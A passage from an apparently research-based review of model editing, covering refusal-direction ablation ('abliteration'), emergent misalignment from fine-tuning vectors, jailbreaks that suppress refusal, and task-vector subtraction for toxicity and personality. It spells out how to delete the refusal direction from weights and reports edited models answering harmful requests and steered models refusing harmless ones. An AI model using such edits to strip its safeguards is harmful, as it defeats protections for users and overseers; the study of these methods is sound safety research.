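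Vectors taken from badly fine-tuned models are a more serious case. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned six models on insecure code, extracted the difference in activations, and added it to the original models. All six then gave more harmful answers than either their original or fine-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning had lowered the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 2.24% to 0.64%, but adding the vector to the original model raised it to 20.45%. A vector from a model that looked safe on that test could therefore still make the original model unsafe. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

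Cao and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but their benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a model that had only stopped refusing would score badly on them. The original studies of emergent misalignment also asked innocent questions and got hostile answers. Part of what Cao and colleagues measured may therefore be a loss of refusal, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

The damage was worst at moderate strength. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of answers that were both harmful and coherent was 0.32% at strength 1, 37.38% at 2.5 and 12.78% at 3. It fell to zero at strength 5 because only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count, not because the model had become safe again.

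## Deleting the refusal direction and what else changes

Companies train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or abuse. Researchers have found that directional ablation, which stops a model from writing along one direction of its residual stream, can undo much of this training. Refusal is a narrow behavior and easy to count, so it is a good test of whether an edit that changes what a model does also changes how it judges.

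### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones, then used the resulting direction in two experiments.

In one experiment, researchers deleted the refusal direction from the models' activations. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction deleted, they refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. In a second experiment, the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because some poses might strain the body.

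These experiments support a causal claim that a probe could not. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in vocabulary, subject and tone, so a direction could separate the two sets by tracking any of these and play no part in refusal. Arditi and colleagues kept the model and the request the same and changed only the direction, so the intervention must have caused the change in behavior. Deletion shows that the models need the direction to refuse normally, and addition shows that it is enough to cause a refusal when nothing in the request calls for one. Either result alone might be a sign of damage, since a broken model may stop refusing and adding a large vector may produce odd replies. It is much harder to explain both results as damage, especially when the replies stay coherent.

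Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of what it does, and they acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. If it represents harm, deleting it should leave the model unable to tell a dangerous request from a safe one, but if it represents declining to help, the edited model may still tell the two apart and answer the dangerous request anyway.

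One of their examples hints at the second possibility. They asked an edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. It didn't refuse, but replied that no such evidence exists and listed reasons to think the Earth is round.

### From activations to weights

Let $r$ be the refusal direction, a vector of length one. For any activation $x$, the number $r^\top x$ measures how far $x$ lies along $r$, and $r r^\top x$ is the part of $x$ that lies along it. Directional ablation subtracts that part:

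$$x' = x - r r^\top x.$$

To make the deletion permanent, Arditi and colleagues apply the same subtraction to every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - r r^\top W.$$

The change to each matrix is the column $r$ times the row $r^\top W$, so it has rank one. Two lines of algebra show that the edited weights do the same thing as deletion from the activations. Suppose that the stream holds $x$, and that a matrix with input $t$ adds $Wt$ to it. Deleting $r$ from the sum gives

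$$(x+Wt)-r r^\top(x+Wt)=(x-r r^\top x)+(W-r r^\top W)\,t$$
$$=x+W't,\qquad\text{because } r^\top x=0.$$

The second line holds because everything that reached the stream earlier went through the same edit, which left $x$ with no component along $r$.

A case with two dimensions makes this concrete. Take

$$r=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $r^\top W=(2,\,1)$, and

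$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1.6&0.8\\1.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&1.2\\0.8&-1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1,1)$, the original matrix outputs $(3,1)$, which has a component of 3 along $r$. The edited matrix outputs $(0.6,-0.8)$, which has no component along $r$. For the input $(1,-2)$, both matrices output $(-3,4)$, because that vector is already at a right angle to $r$.

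The second input shows why this kind of edit can be so specific. Unlike a steering vector stored in a bias, ablation changes an output only if the output has a component along $r$. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the edit removes one of them. However, it removes everything the model writes along that dimension, including anything unrelated to refusal, and it is impossible to tell from the algebra what else is there.

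The equivalence also requires deleting the direction everywhere. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) deleted it from the activations at a single layer of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model switched from complying to refusing on 33 and from refusing to complying on 17. Five random directions of the same size changed none of its decisions, so the direction clearly affected refusal, but deleting it at one layer changed which requests the model refused instead of removing refusal. An edit to the same model's weights removed refusal completely on a held-out set of harmful requests.

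### What the first tests found

Arditi and colleagues measured how often the models gave harmful answers to 159 requests from a standard benchmark, before and after the edit. The rate rose from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B and from 8.5% to 78.0% for Qwen 72B.

In the Llama-2 models, the edit's effect depended on the system prompt. The default prompt, which instructs the models to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, reduced the edited Llama-2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 79.9% to 22.6%. This suggests that the edit had not erased the model's ability to recognize harmful requests, although the rate would also fall if the prompt made the model refuse more requests of every kind. The same prompt made almost no difference to the edited Qwen 7B, which still gave harmful answers to 75.5% of requests.

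The edits lowered scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by less than one percentage point on average, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B was the main exception, losing 6.3 points on the GSM8K math problems.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, however, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, so a model trained to be cautious about these subjects may answer differently without that caution. This is plausible, but it also means that the edit affected more than refusal, because none of these questions asks for help with a harmful act and the edited models were more likely to get them wrong.

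### More than one kind of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a request is too vague to answer, calls for abilities they lack, or assumes they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were close to 0. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for vague or impossible requests.

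Adding the directions hid these differences. At high strength, each direction made the models refuse nearly everything, with a few exceptions such as the direction for incomplete requests, which was weaker in Llama and Qwen. The refusals differed mainly in wording. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, another produced terse confusion, and others produced moral disapproval or professional disclaimers.

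Steering made the models much more likely to refuse, but no better at choosing what to refuse. Half of the 200 test requests deserved a refusal, so a model that refused everything would be right 50% of the time. The steered models were right between 47.5% and 53.5% of the time.

Deleting directions revealed the differences between kinds of refusal more clearly. Removing the direction for safety refusals suppressed those refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Most directions also had little effect on other kinds of refusal. On a common pool of requests that the unedited Gemma had refused, no direction taken from a single kind of refusal reversed more than 14.1% of the decisions. Deleting a direction computed from all the kinds together suppressed refusals much more broadly, and Joad and colleagues infer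 that the kinds share a common core.

Joad and colleagues found more evidence for a core shared by most kinds of refusal when they used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. A small group of features appeared in most kinds of refusal, and a longer list appeared only in particular styles or subjects. The single refusal direction reported in 2024 therefore looks like a good summary of this shared core in many models, but an incomplete account of refusal. Joad and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights and make no claim about much larger ones.

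Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer and can settle on a refusal along the way. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four such models 1,946 prompts, sampling up to five chains of thought for each prompt and up to five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they also shared a chain of thought. In one model, opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite decisions.

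Deleting a refusal direction made all four reasoning models more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction whose deletion made the model reliably compliant. Deleting one direction reversed 4% of refusals, deleting another reversed none, and deleting a third stopped most refusals only by making the model incoherent.

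Ordinary chat models also differ in how much refusal an edit removes. The edit that took refusal to zero in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B only lowered it from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer model releases and found that the refusal left after editing varied with the model and the method.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

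If a model uses one representation to detect harm and another to refuse, an edit could remove the refusal representation without affecting the model's ability to detect harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation by studying chat models' mistakes, such as accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

Researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the formatting that follows it, which tells the model to begin its reply. Harmful requests that the model accepted looked like other harmful requests at the first point, but like other accepted requests at the second. Likewise, harmless requests that the model refused looked like other harmless requests at the first point and like other refused requests at the second. The models seemed to encode whether a request was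 harmful before they determined the reply, and the reply did not always match what they had encoded.

A direction taken from the first point tracks harm, and one from the second tracks refusal. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1. Adding either one makes the model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They rewrote each request as a question about harm, such as whether a user's wish to make a cake could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Its normal answer for the cake was "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

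A reader raised a good objection in the discussion under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online summary of the work. In this test, "No" is both the correct answer for a cake and the kind of word models use to refuse. The refusal direction might simply make the model produce such words, in which case the unchanged answer would reveal little about the model's judgment. The reply largely accepted the point, describing the direction's effect as shallow and as directly eliciting refusal words.

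The results for harmful requests support the objection. When the question was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", which is the wrong answer. So the test does not establish that the model's judgment stayed intact when the direction was added. It does show that the direction isn't a representation of harm, because increasing perceived harm should have pushed the answers toward "Certainly".

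Evidence that the harm direction changes judgments is less consistent across models. Reblitz-Richardson repeated that part of the test and reversed 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reversal rate was initially 23% but fell to zero when the experiment matched the size of the push and included a random direction for comparison.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also supports the separation between detecting harm and refusing. In the multilingual model it describes, the signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests is strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies a refusal grows toward the last ones. The two directions are nearly at right angles in every layer. The model detects harm in all the languages tested but refuses unevenly across them, which makes sense if detection and refusal depend on different parts of the network.

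Some prompts written to get around safety training seem to suppress the refusal signal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful, according to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the harm signal directly. In Qwen2, it identified 75% of one class of persuasive prompts, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that ties the harm and refusal directions together, so that it is harder to suppress one without the other.

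### 21,600 decisions with nothing to refuse

"Abliteration" is a popular name for deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights. People who share abliterated models often describe the edit as removing only refusal. Benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics can miss changes in a model's inclinations, such as its willingness to take risks. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for changes of that kind.

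The experiment used Fafuła's simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. AI analysts write briefs about a company, and others argue for and against its shares. A model acting as research director then predicts whether the price will go up or down. It also gives a time horizon, its reasons, the main risks, a one-sentence "confession" of what counts against its decision, and its confidence from 0 to 1. Fafuła kept all the earlier material the same and changed only the model that made the final decision.

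The experiment used Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, each in its official version and in a version edited to remove refusals. The four versions each judged 60 stocks five times for each of 18 weeks, making 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in all. None of them refused, and the official versions completed all 10,800 of their decisions at the first attempt. The edit therefore had no refusals to remove on this task, so any difference between the versions is a side effect.

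Predicting whether a stock will rise or fall a week ahead is close to guessing, which is partly why Fafuła chose the task. If neither version of the model can predict the market, a steady difference between their forecasts reflects an inclination rather than better analysis.

| Edited version minus official version | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
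| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words of confession | +1.39 | +1.00 |
| Predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

Both edited models were more optimistic, by 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 points for Qwen (95% confidence intervals). Fafuła computed these intervals by resampling whole weeks, because decisions made in the same week depend on the same market news and so aren't independent.

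The 15.4% rise in the Warsaw index of large companies over the period cannot explain the gap, because both versions of each model received the same evidence about the same market. The gap also appeared in weeks when the index fell, with the edited Gemma 9.0 points more optimistic than the official version and the edited Qwen 10.3 points more optimistic. The edit did not make the models better at investing either. The edited Gemma's simulated returns were higher than the official version's when the market rose and lower when it fell.

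Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models. Fafuła takes this as evidence against the edit simply removing a restraint on what the models would express, since that should have raised confidence in both. The argument depends heavily on Gemma, whose average confidence fell by less than one hundredth of the scale, a reliable but barely noticeable difference. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less changed more, rising from 16% to 30%. Its predictions were no less stable, however. When asked five times about the same stock in the same week, every version gave a consistent answer in the great majority of cases.

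General damage to the models does not explain the results either. Qwen followed the required format equally well before and after the edit, yet its confidence and time horizon shifted substantially. Gemma became slightly less precise about what would change its answer, naming a specific price or level 85% of the time instead of 95%.

Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, and only the first, that the edited models would be more optimistic, held up. The second was that the edited models would make fewer decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but such decisions made up at most 0.2% of the total in every version, so there was almost nothing to compare. Fafuła added a cutoff of 0.60 after seeing the data, and at that cutoff the edited Gemma made more low-confidence decisions. The third prediction was that the edited models would express less doubt in their confessions.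 Fafuła had promised to fix the list of doubt words in advance but drew it up only after the run, and reports the result as exploratory. When the count included words like "although", Gemma's doubt score rose.

In the study's first run, the edited Gemma read garbled instructions, and the effects could have been mistaken for effects of the edit. Every chat model comes with a template, a small file that arranges the instructions and messages into the text the model reads. The edited Gemma's template was outdated and wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and turned line breaks into visible code. Fafuła found the fault by comparing the number of tokens each version of the model received, discarded all of the edited Gemma's decisions, and collected them again with the official template. For Qwen, the token counts had matched in all 1,080 combinations of stock and week. In an earlier pilot,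 the two versions of the model had been compressed by different methods, and the pilot's main finding about confidence did not replicate in the clean data.

These checks provide fairly convincing evidence that these particular files differ in optimism. It is less certain that deleting the refusal direction caused the difference. Both edited models came from one supplier, whose exact procedure is not fully public, so the files may contain other changes. The study also did not test a random edit of the same size for comparison. It has a single author and covers one task, in one language (Polish) and one role. Fafuła notes that the optimism could be part of a broader tendency to be positive or agreeable, which only tests outside finance could reveal.

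### Refusal and moral judgment

A more direct test is to ask an edited model what is right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson gave three models 48 scenarios that called for a moral verdict, before and after deleting the refusal direction from their weights.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests, before and after | Correct moral verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
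| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

The changes in OLMo and Qwen were no larger than those from random edits of the same size. Both models stopped refusing altogether but judged the scenarios about as well as before. In all three models, a probe could still detect moral content in the activations perfectly after the edit.

After the refusal direction was deleted, Llama gave seven fewer correct moral verdicts out of 48, while random edits left its score almost unchanged. With the edit at half strength, Llama already gave four fewer, even though its refusal rate had not yet dropped from 90%.

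Reblitz-Richardson explains the difference by what each model's refusal depends on. The experiment swapped parts of the activations between matched harmful and harmless requests and measured how much the model's internal signals for refusal and moral judgment changed as a result. In OLMo, swapping only three directions that carry moral content reproduced 27% of the full effect on refusal and 46% of the full effect on judgment. Swapping 16 directions reproduced 66% of the effect on judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and little else that the model represents about morality. In Llama, the corresponding figures were 85% for refusal and 79% for judgment, so the two seem to depend on many of the same representations. If so, deleting Llama's refusal direction would also remove some of what the model uses for moral judgment.

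This explanation fits the three models but is not yet well established. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for a summary measure of the gap between refusal and judgment includes zero. The Qwen result was indeterminate. The models also differ in size, training data and other respects, any of which might explain why the edit damaged only one of them.

OLMo's training history supports the same conclusion, however. Ai2 publishes versions of the model from many stages of training, which let Reblitz-Richardson track both representations over time. The directions for moral content were almost fully formed before the model had any training as an assistant. Later training rotated them by about 40 degrees, after which they stayed stable. Before assistant training, the refusal direction had only a weak precursor, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its final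 form. In OLMo, at least, refusal is largely a late addition to a model that could already tell right from wrong in the test scenarios, which would explain why an edit can remove it so cleanly.

A refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of a model's values. Deleting the refusal direction made OLMo and Qwen answer harmful requests they had previously refused, with no clear change in their moral verdicts. Llama's verdicts got worse even though it still refused as often as before. The stock predictions of the edited Gemma and Qwen3 also changed. Nobody intended the changes in Llama's verdicts or in the stock predictions, and the refusal tests people normally run on such models would have missed both.

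## Subtracting a task vector: toxicity and personality

Directional ablation starts from two contrasting sets of texts. Subtracting a task vector starts from a model that somebody has deliberately trained to behave badly. Let $\theta_{\text{start}}$ be the weights of the original model, written as one long list, and $\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$ the weights of the same model after training on, say, abusive comments. The task vector and the edit are

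$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{start}},\qquad \theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta_{\text{start}}-\lambda\tau .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda=1$, every weight moves as far as it moved in fine-tuning, but in the opposite direction.

To make a model less abusive, a researcher fine-tunes a copy of it on abusive text, records how much each weight changed, and subtracts those changes from the original weights. The method is attractive partly because it is easy to collect examples of abuse but hard to list everything a civil model should do. However, fine-tuning only finds weight changes that make abuse likely. Nothing guarantees that equal changes in the opposite direction will make the model less abusive or leave its other behavior intact.

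### The GPT-2 experiment

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and tried it on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model that continues text and was not trained as an assistant. They fine-tuned it on online comments with a toxicity rating above 0.8 out of 1, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. Each version of the model generated 1,000 texts, which a classifier scored for toxicity. To check for damage, they measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, on Wikipedia articles.

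| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |

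The random vector changed nothing, so the drop from 4.8% to 0.8% depended on the edit's direction, not just its size. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so the model gets steadily worse at predicting toxic comments. It eliminated toxic outputs only by destroying the model. Subtraction also did better on both measures than the obvious alternative, fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, but the margin was small, with 8 toxic texts in a thousand against 18.

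A parallel experiment on images shows the side effects more clearly. Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and subtracted vectors for eight tasks such as recognizing traffic signs. In the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much, to 72.9%, but left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%.

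The only check on specificity for GPT-2 was how well the model predicted encyclopedia articles, and a model could get worse at conversation without doing worse on that test.

### What else a task vector contains

A model fine-tuned on abusive comments learns not only to be abusive but also to write short, informal messages addressed to another person. The task vector contains both changes, and subtracting it reverses both.

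Imagine a model with only two weights. One controls how readily it insults people, the other how well it holds a conversation, and the model starts at $(5,6)$. Training on abusive chat moves it to $(9,9)$, so $\tau=(4,3)$. Subtracting the whole vector at $\lambda=1$ gives

$$(5,6)-(4,3)=(1,3).$$

The insults have nearly gone, but the model has also lost half its ability to converse. Now suppose that training the same model on ordinary chat produces the vector $(0,3)$. The comparison shows which part of $\tau$ comes from chat in general:

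$$\tau=\underbrace{(4,0)}_{\text{unique}}+\underbrace{(0,3)}_{\text{shared}}.$$

Subtracting only the unique part gives $(1,6)$, which removes the same amount of insult and leaves conversation unchanged. The less the vector contains besides the target behavior, the less subtracting it affects other behaviors.

Subtracting one fine-tuned model's task vector from another's can also cancel the part they share. If training on unusually courteous chat gives the vector $(-2,3)$, the difference between the abusive and courteous vectors is $(6,0)$, and subtracting two-thirds of that difference also gives $(1,6)$. Contrastive weight steering, from the earlier comparison on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, works this way.

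In real models, no single weight stands for insults, so a researcher has to estimate the shared part from other task vectors. The behavior someone wants to keep may also overlap with the one they want to remove. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) analyzes this overlap mathematically for vectors in activation space. Subtracting one trait while keeping another is easiest when their directions are at right angles or opposed, and gets harder as they align. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) derives a similar result for weights, in which the usable range of $\lambda$ depends on the correlation between the two tasks.

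### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, subtracted vectors for the Big Five, a standard set of traits for describing human personality. For each trait, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a high level and another for a low level, each on 10,000 dialogues, which gave ten vectors. Because all ten came from training on conversation, the vectors probably had a large part in common.

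The traits were measured with interview questions, such as "Do you worry a lot?", adapted from the 44 items of a standard questionnaire. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (strongly). On a sample of 400 answers, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with human ratings.

Adding the vectors raised or lowered each trait's score almost in step with the strength of the edit, and could set agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9. With the low-agreeableness vector added at double strength, the model generated the line "you're just a pawn in my game". Subtracting the vectors at $\lambda=1$ gave less orderly results.

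| Questionnaire score (1 to 5) | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Fine-tuned for a high level | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Fine-tuned for a low level | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-level vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-level vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

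Subtracting the high-level vectors lowered all five scores, as expected. Subtracting the low-level vectors should have raised them, but in Sun, Baek and Kim's table all five scores also fell below those of the original model. This contradicts their written claim that the scores rose.

The two sets of results allow a rough estimate of how much the shared part matters. This assumes that subtracting the shared part always lowers a score, and that the trait-specific part then raises or lowers it by an equal amount, depending on which vector is subtracted. Under these assumptions, the shared part lowers scores by about 1.0 point on average, and the trait-specific part shifts them by about 0.45. The shared effect is larger for every trait.

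Sun, Baek and Kim also found that the ten vectors overlap, with cosine similarities above 0.3. If high and low extraversion were opposite changes to the model, their vectors would have a negative cosine similarity.

The edited models' answers suggest that the shared part affects how the model converses in general. The prompt told the model to imagine being a real person, yet some answers contained disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". Such an answer shows no sign of any trait, so a rater will tend to score it low on all of them. Sun, Baek and Kim conclude that subtraction removed some of the model's general ability to converse. Training on human-like dialogue may also have weakened the model's AI-assistant habits, and reversing that training may have exaggerated them. Either way, much of the fall in the scores had little to do with the trait in question.

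### Separating the shared part

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, developed a way to estimate the shared part and leave it out of the subtraction. They treat the change to each weight matrix separately. Such a change, $W_i$, can write only to certain output directions, and a projection matrix $P_i$ keeps whatever lies along those directions and deletes the rest. If two task vectors both write to a direction $z$, then $z$ survives both projections:

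$$P_1P_2z=P_1z=z .$$

A direction that only one of them uses shrinks or disappears. For two vectors, the factor by which a direction shrinks (an eigenvalue of $P_1P_2$) is the squared cosine of the angle between the nearest directions in the two sets. Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if this factor is above 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees. With $P_{\text{shared}}$ as the projection onto all the shared directions, the split is

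$$W_{\text{shared}}=P_{\text{shared}}W,\qquad W_{\text{unique}}=W-W_{\text{shared}} .$$

The split is informative only if each change is confined to some of the available directions, as a LoRA adapter's is. A full-rank square matrix of changes writes to every direction, so everything would count as shared.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, two collections of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. They fine-tuned the model on toxic text from each collection and compared the resulting vectors with those of seven public models, trained on material such as physics, Roman history and general instructions. Then they subtracted only what was unique to the toxic vectors. The last column of the table below averages four tests of reasoning and knowledge, and its bottom row gives a separate figure for each of the two edited models.

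| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average on control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

Subtracting the whole vector barely reduced toxicity on ToxiGen and lowered scores on the control tests by more than four points. Subtracting only the unique part reduced toxicity far more and lowered the control scores by less than two points. The ToxiGen score fell by 47 percentage points, or about 59% of its original value, though Damirchi and colleagues describe this as a 47% reduction. A rival method that edits selected rows of the weight matrices scored 39.9 on ToxiGen and 5.17 on RealToxicityPrompts, so the new method was clearly better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

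The choice of comparison models also mattered. As Damirchi and colleagues increased the strength of the subtraction, the control scores fell fastest when they had used only two task vectors to find the shared part, and slowest when they had used the full set. "Unique" therefore means only that none of the comparison models had the same change. If the toxic texts also have unusual spelling or slang, that will count as unique too, unless one of the comparison models learned it.

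These results are good evidence that the shared part causes much of the collateral damage. They are weaker evidence about toxicity in general, because each vector and its test used prompts from the same collection.

### How much to subtract

Ilharco and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying several settings on a validation set, but reported results only for the one they chose. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) reports a full sweep. Its experiments are on image recognition, not on a language model's values or other dispositions, so they are useful here only for the general shape of the curve of results against $\lambda$.

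Their edit also differs from plain subtraction. They measured how fine-tuning changed the match between images and captions, then solved for a change to the model's last layer that reverses this shift. Setting $\lambda=1$ is meant to reverse the whole shift. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four models and eight tasks. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are the controls.

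| Strength $\lambda$ | Removed task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −24.75 | −0.39 | −1.08 |
| 1 | −36.26 | −2.67 | −4.21 |
| 1.5 | −42.37 | −6.62 | −9.75 |
| 2 | −46.72 | −11.77 | −17.05 |
| 4 | −52.64 | −35.16 | −44.14 |

Raising $\lambda$ to 1 lowered the target score by 36 points and the CIFAR-100 score by less than 3. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowered the target by another 10 points and CIFAR-100 by 9, and raising it from 2 to 4 lowered the target by 6 more and CIFAR-100 by 23. Park and Cho point out that nothing in their formula protects other abilities, so the edit keeps changing them after the target has mostly gone. They recommend using the smallest $\lambda$ that removes enough of the target.

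Plain weight subtraction, tested only at $\lambda=1$, lowered the target score by 30.1 points. It also lowered the CIFAR-100 score by 13.4 points, but the ImageNet score by only about 1.6. With just one control test, it could have looked much worse or much better than the paper's own edit, depending on which test was chosen.

Robots provide a harsher test, because a small error early in a movement can spoil the rest of it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, took a model that controls a simulated robot arm and subtracted vectors for ten skills, such as opening a drawer, one at a time. At $\lambda=1$, five of the targeted skills failed while the model's other skills partly survived, three resisted the edit, and two failed along with every other skill. At $\lambda=1.5$, subtracting any one of the vectors made every skill fail.

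Wang, Guo and colleagues took the five skills they could remove selectively, chose the best strength for each, and tested the robot from new starting positions. Each edit made the target skill fail in all 20 trials. The other nine skills kept an average of 52% of their normal success rate, ranging from 78% for one edit to 4% for another. Subtracting several vectors together did more damage, and with three or more the robot could do nothing, even though the researchers had reduced the strength to compensate.

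The robot results also complicate the idea that overlap explains the damage. The vectors for the ten skills were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.011, and this average did not predict which groups of skills would survive. Low similarity between whole vectors is therefore not enough to make an edit safe, because two changes can involve different weights and still disturb the same behavior.

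Wang, Guo and colleagues also ran a relearning test on one skill. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, while a model that had never learned the skill still failed in all 20, so subtraction had suppressed the skill rather than removed it. One run on one skill doesn't settle whether the same is true of toxicity in a language model, but there is some reason to expect it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that a common kind of safety training leaves the weights that promote toxic text in place and steers the model's activations around them. A low rate of toxic output doesn't show whether toxicity was removed or only suppressed.

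### Less of a trait or its opposite

The personality results suggest that subtracting a task vector mostly reduces whatever the training added. Subtracting the disagreeable vector did not make the model more agreeable than before, as it would have if the vector were a pure change along a scale from disagreeable to agreeable. The model with the agreeable vector subtracted scored 2.60 for agreeableness, slightly below the neutral point of 3, while the model trained to be disagreeable scored 1.33.

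For extraversion and neuroticism, subtracting the high-level vector gave even lower scores than training for the low level did (1.35 against 1.95, and 1.30 against 2.20). The subtracted models may have denied having feelings, which gets the lowest score for both traits. That is more likely than subtraction making a model more introverted than training on thousands of examples of introversion did. Because 1 means "not at all" on this scale, a calm character and a model that has stopped expressing any character can get the same score.

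Toxicity classifiers have the same limitation. They detect abuse, so a bland text scores as well as a considerate one. This hardly matters if the goal is only to reduce insults. A developer who wants a considerate model would do better to train for consideration and add the resulting vector, since adding vectors moved personality scores in the intended direction for all five traits.

### What a questionnaire score measures

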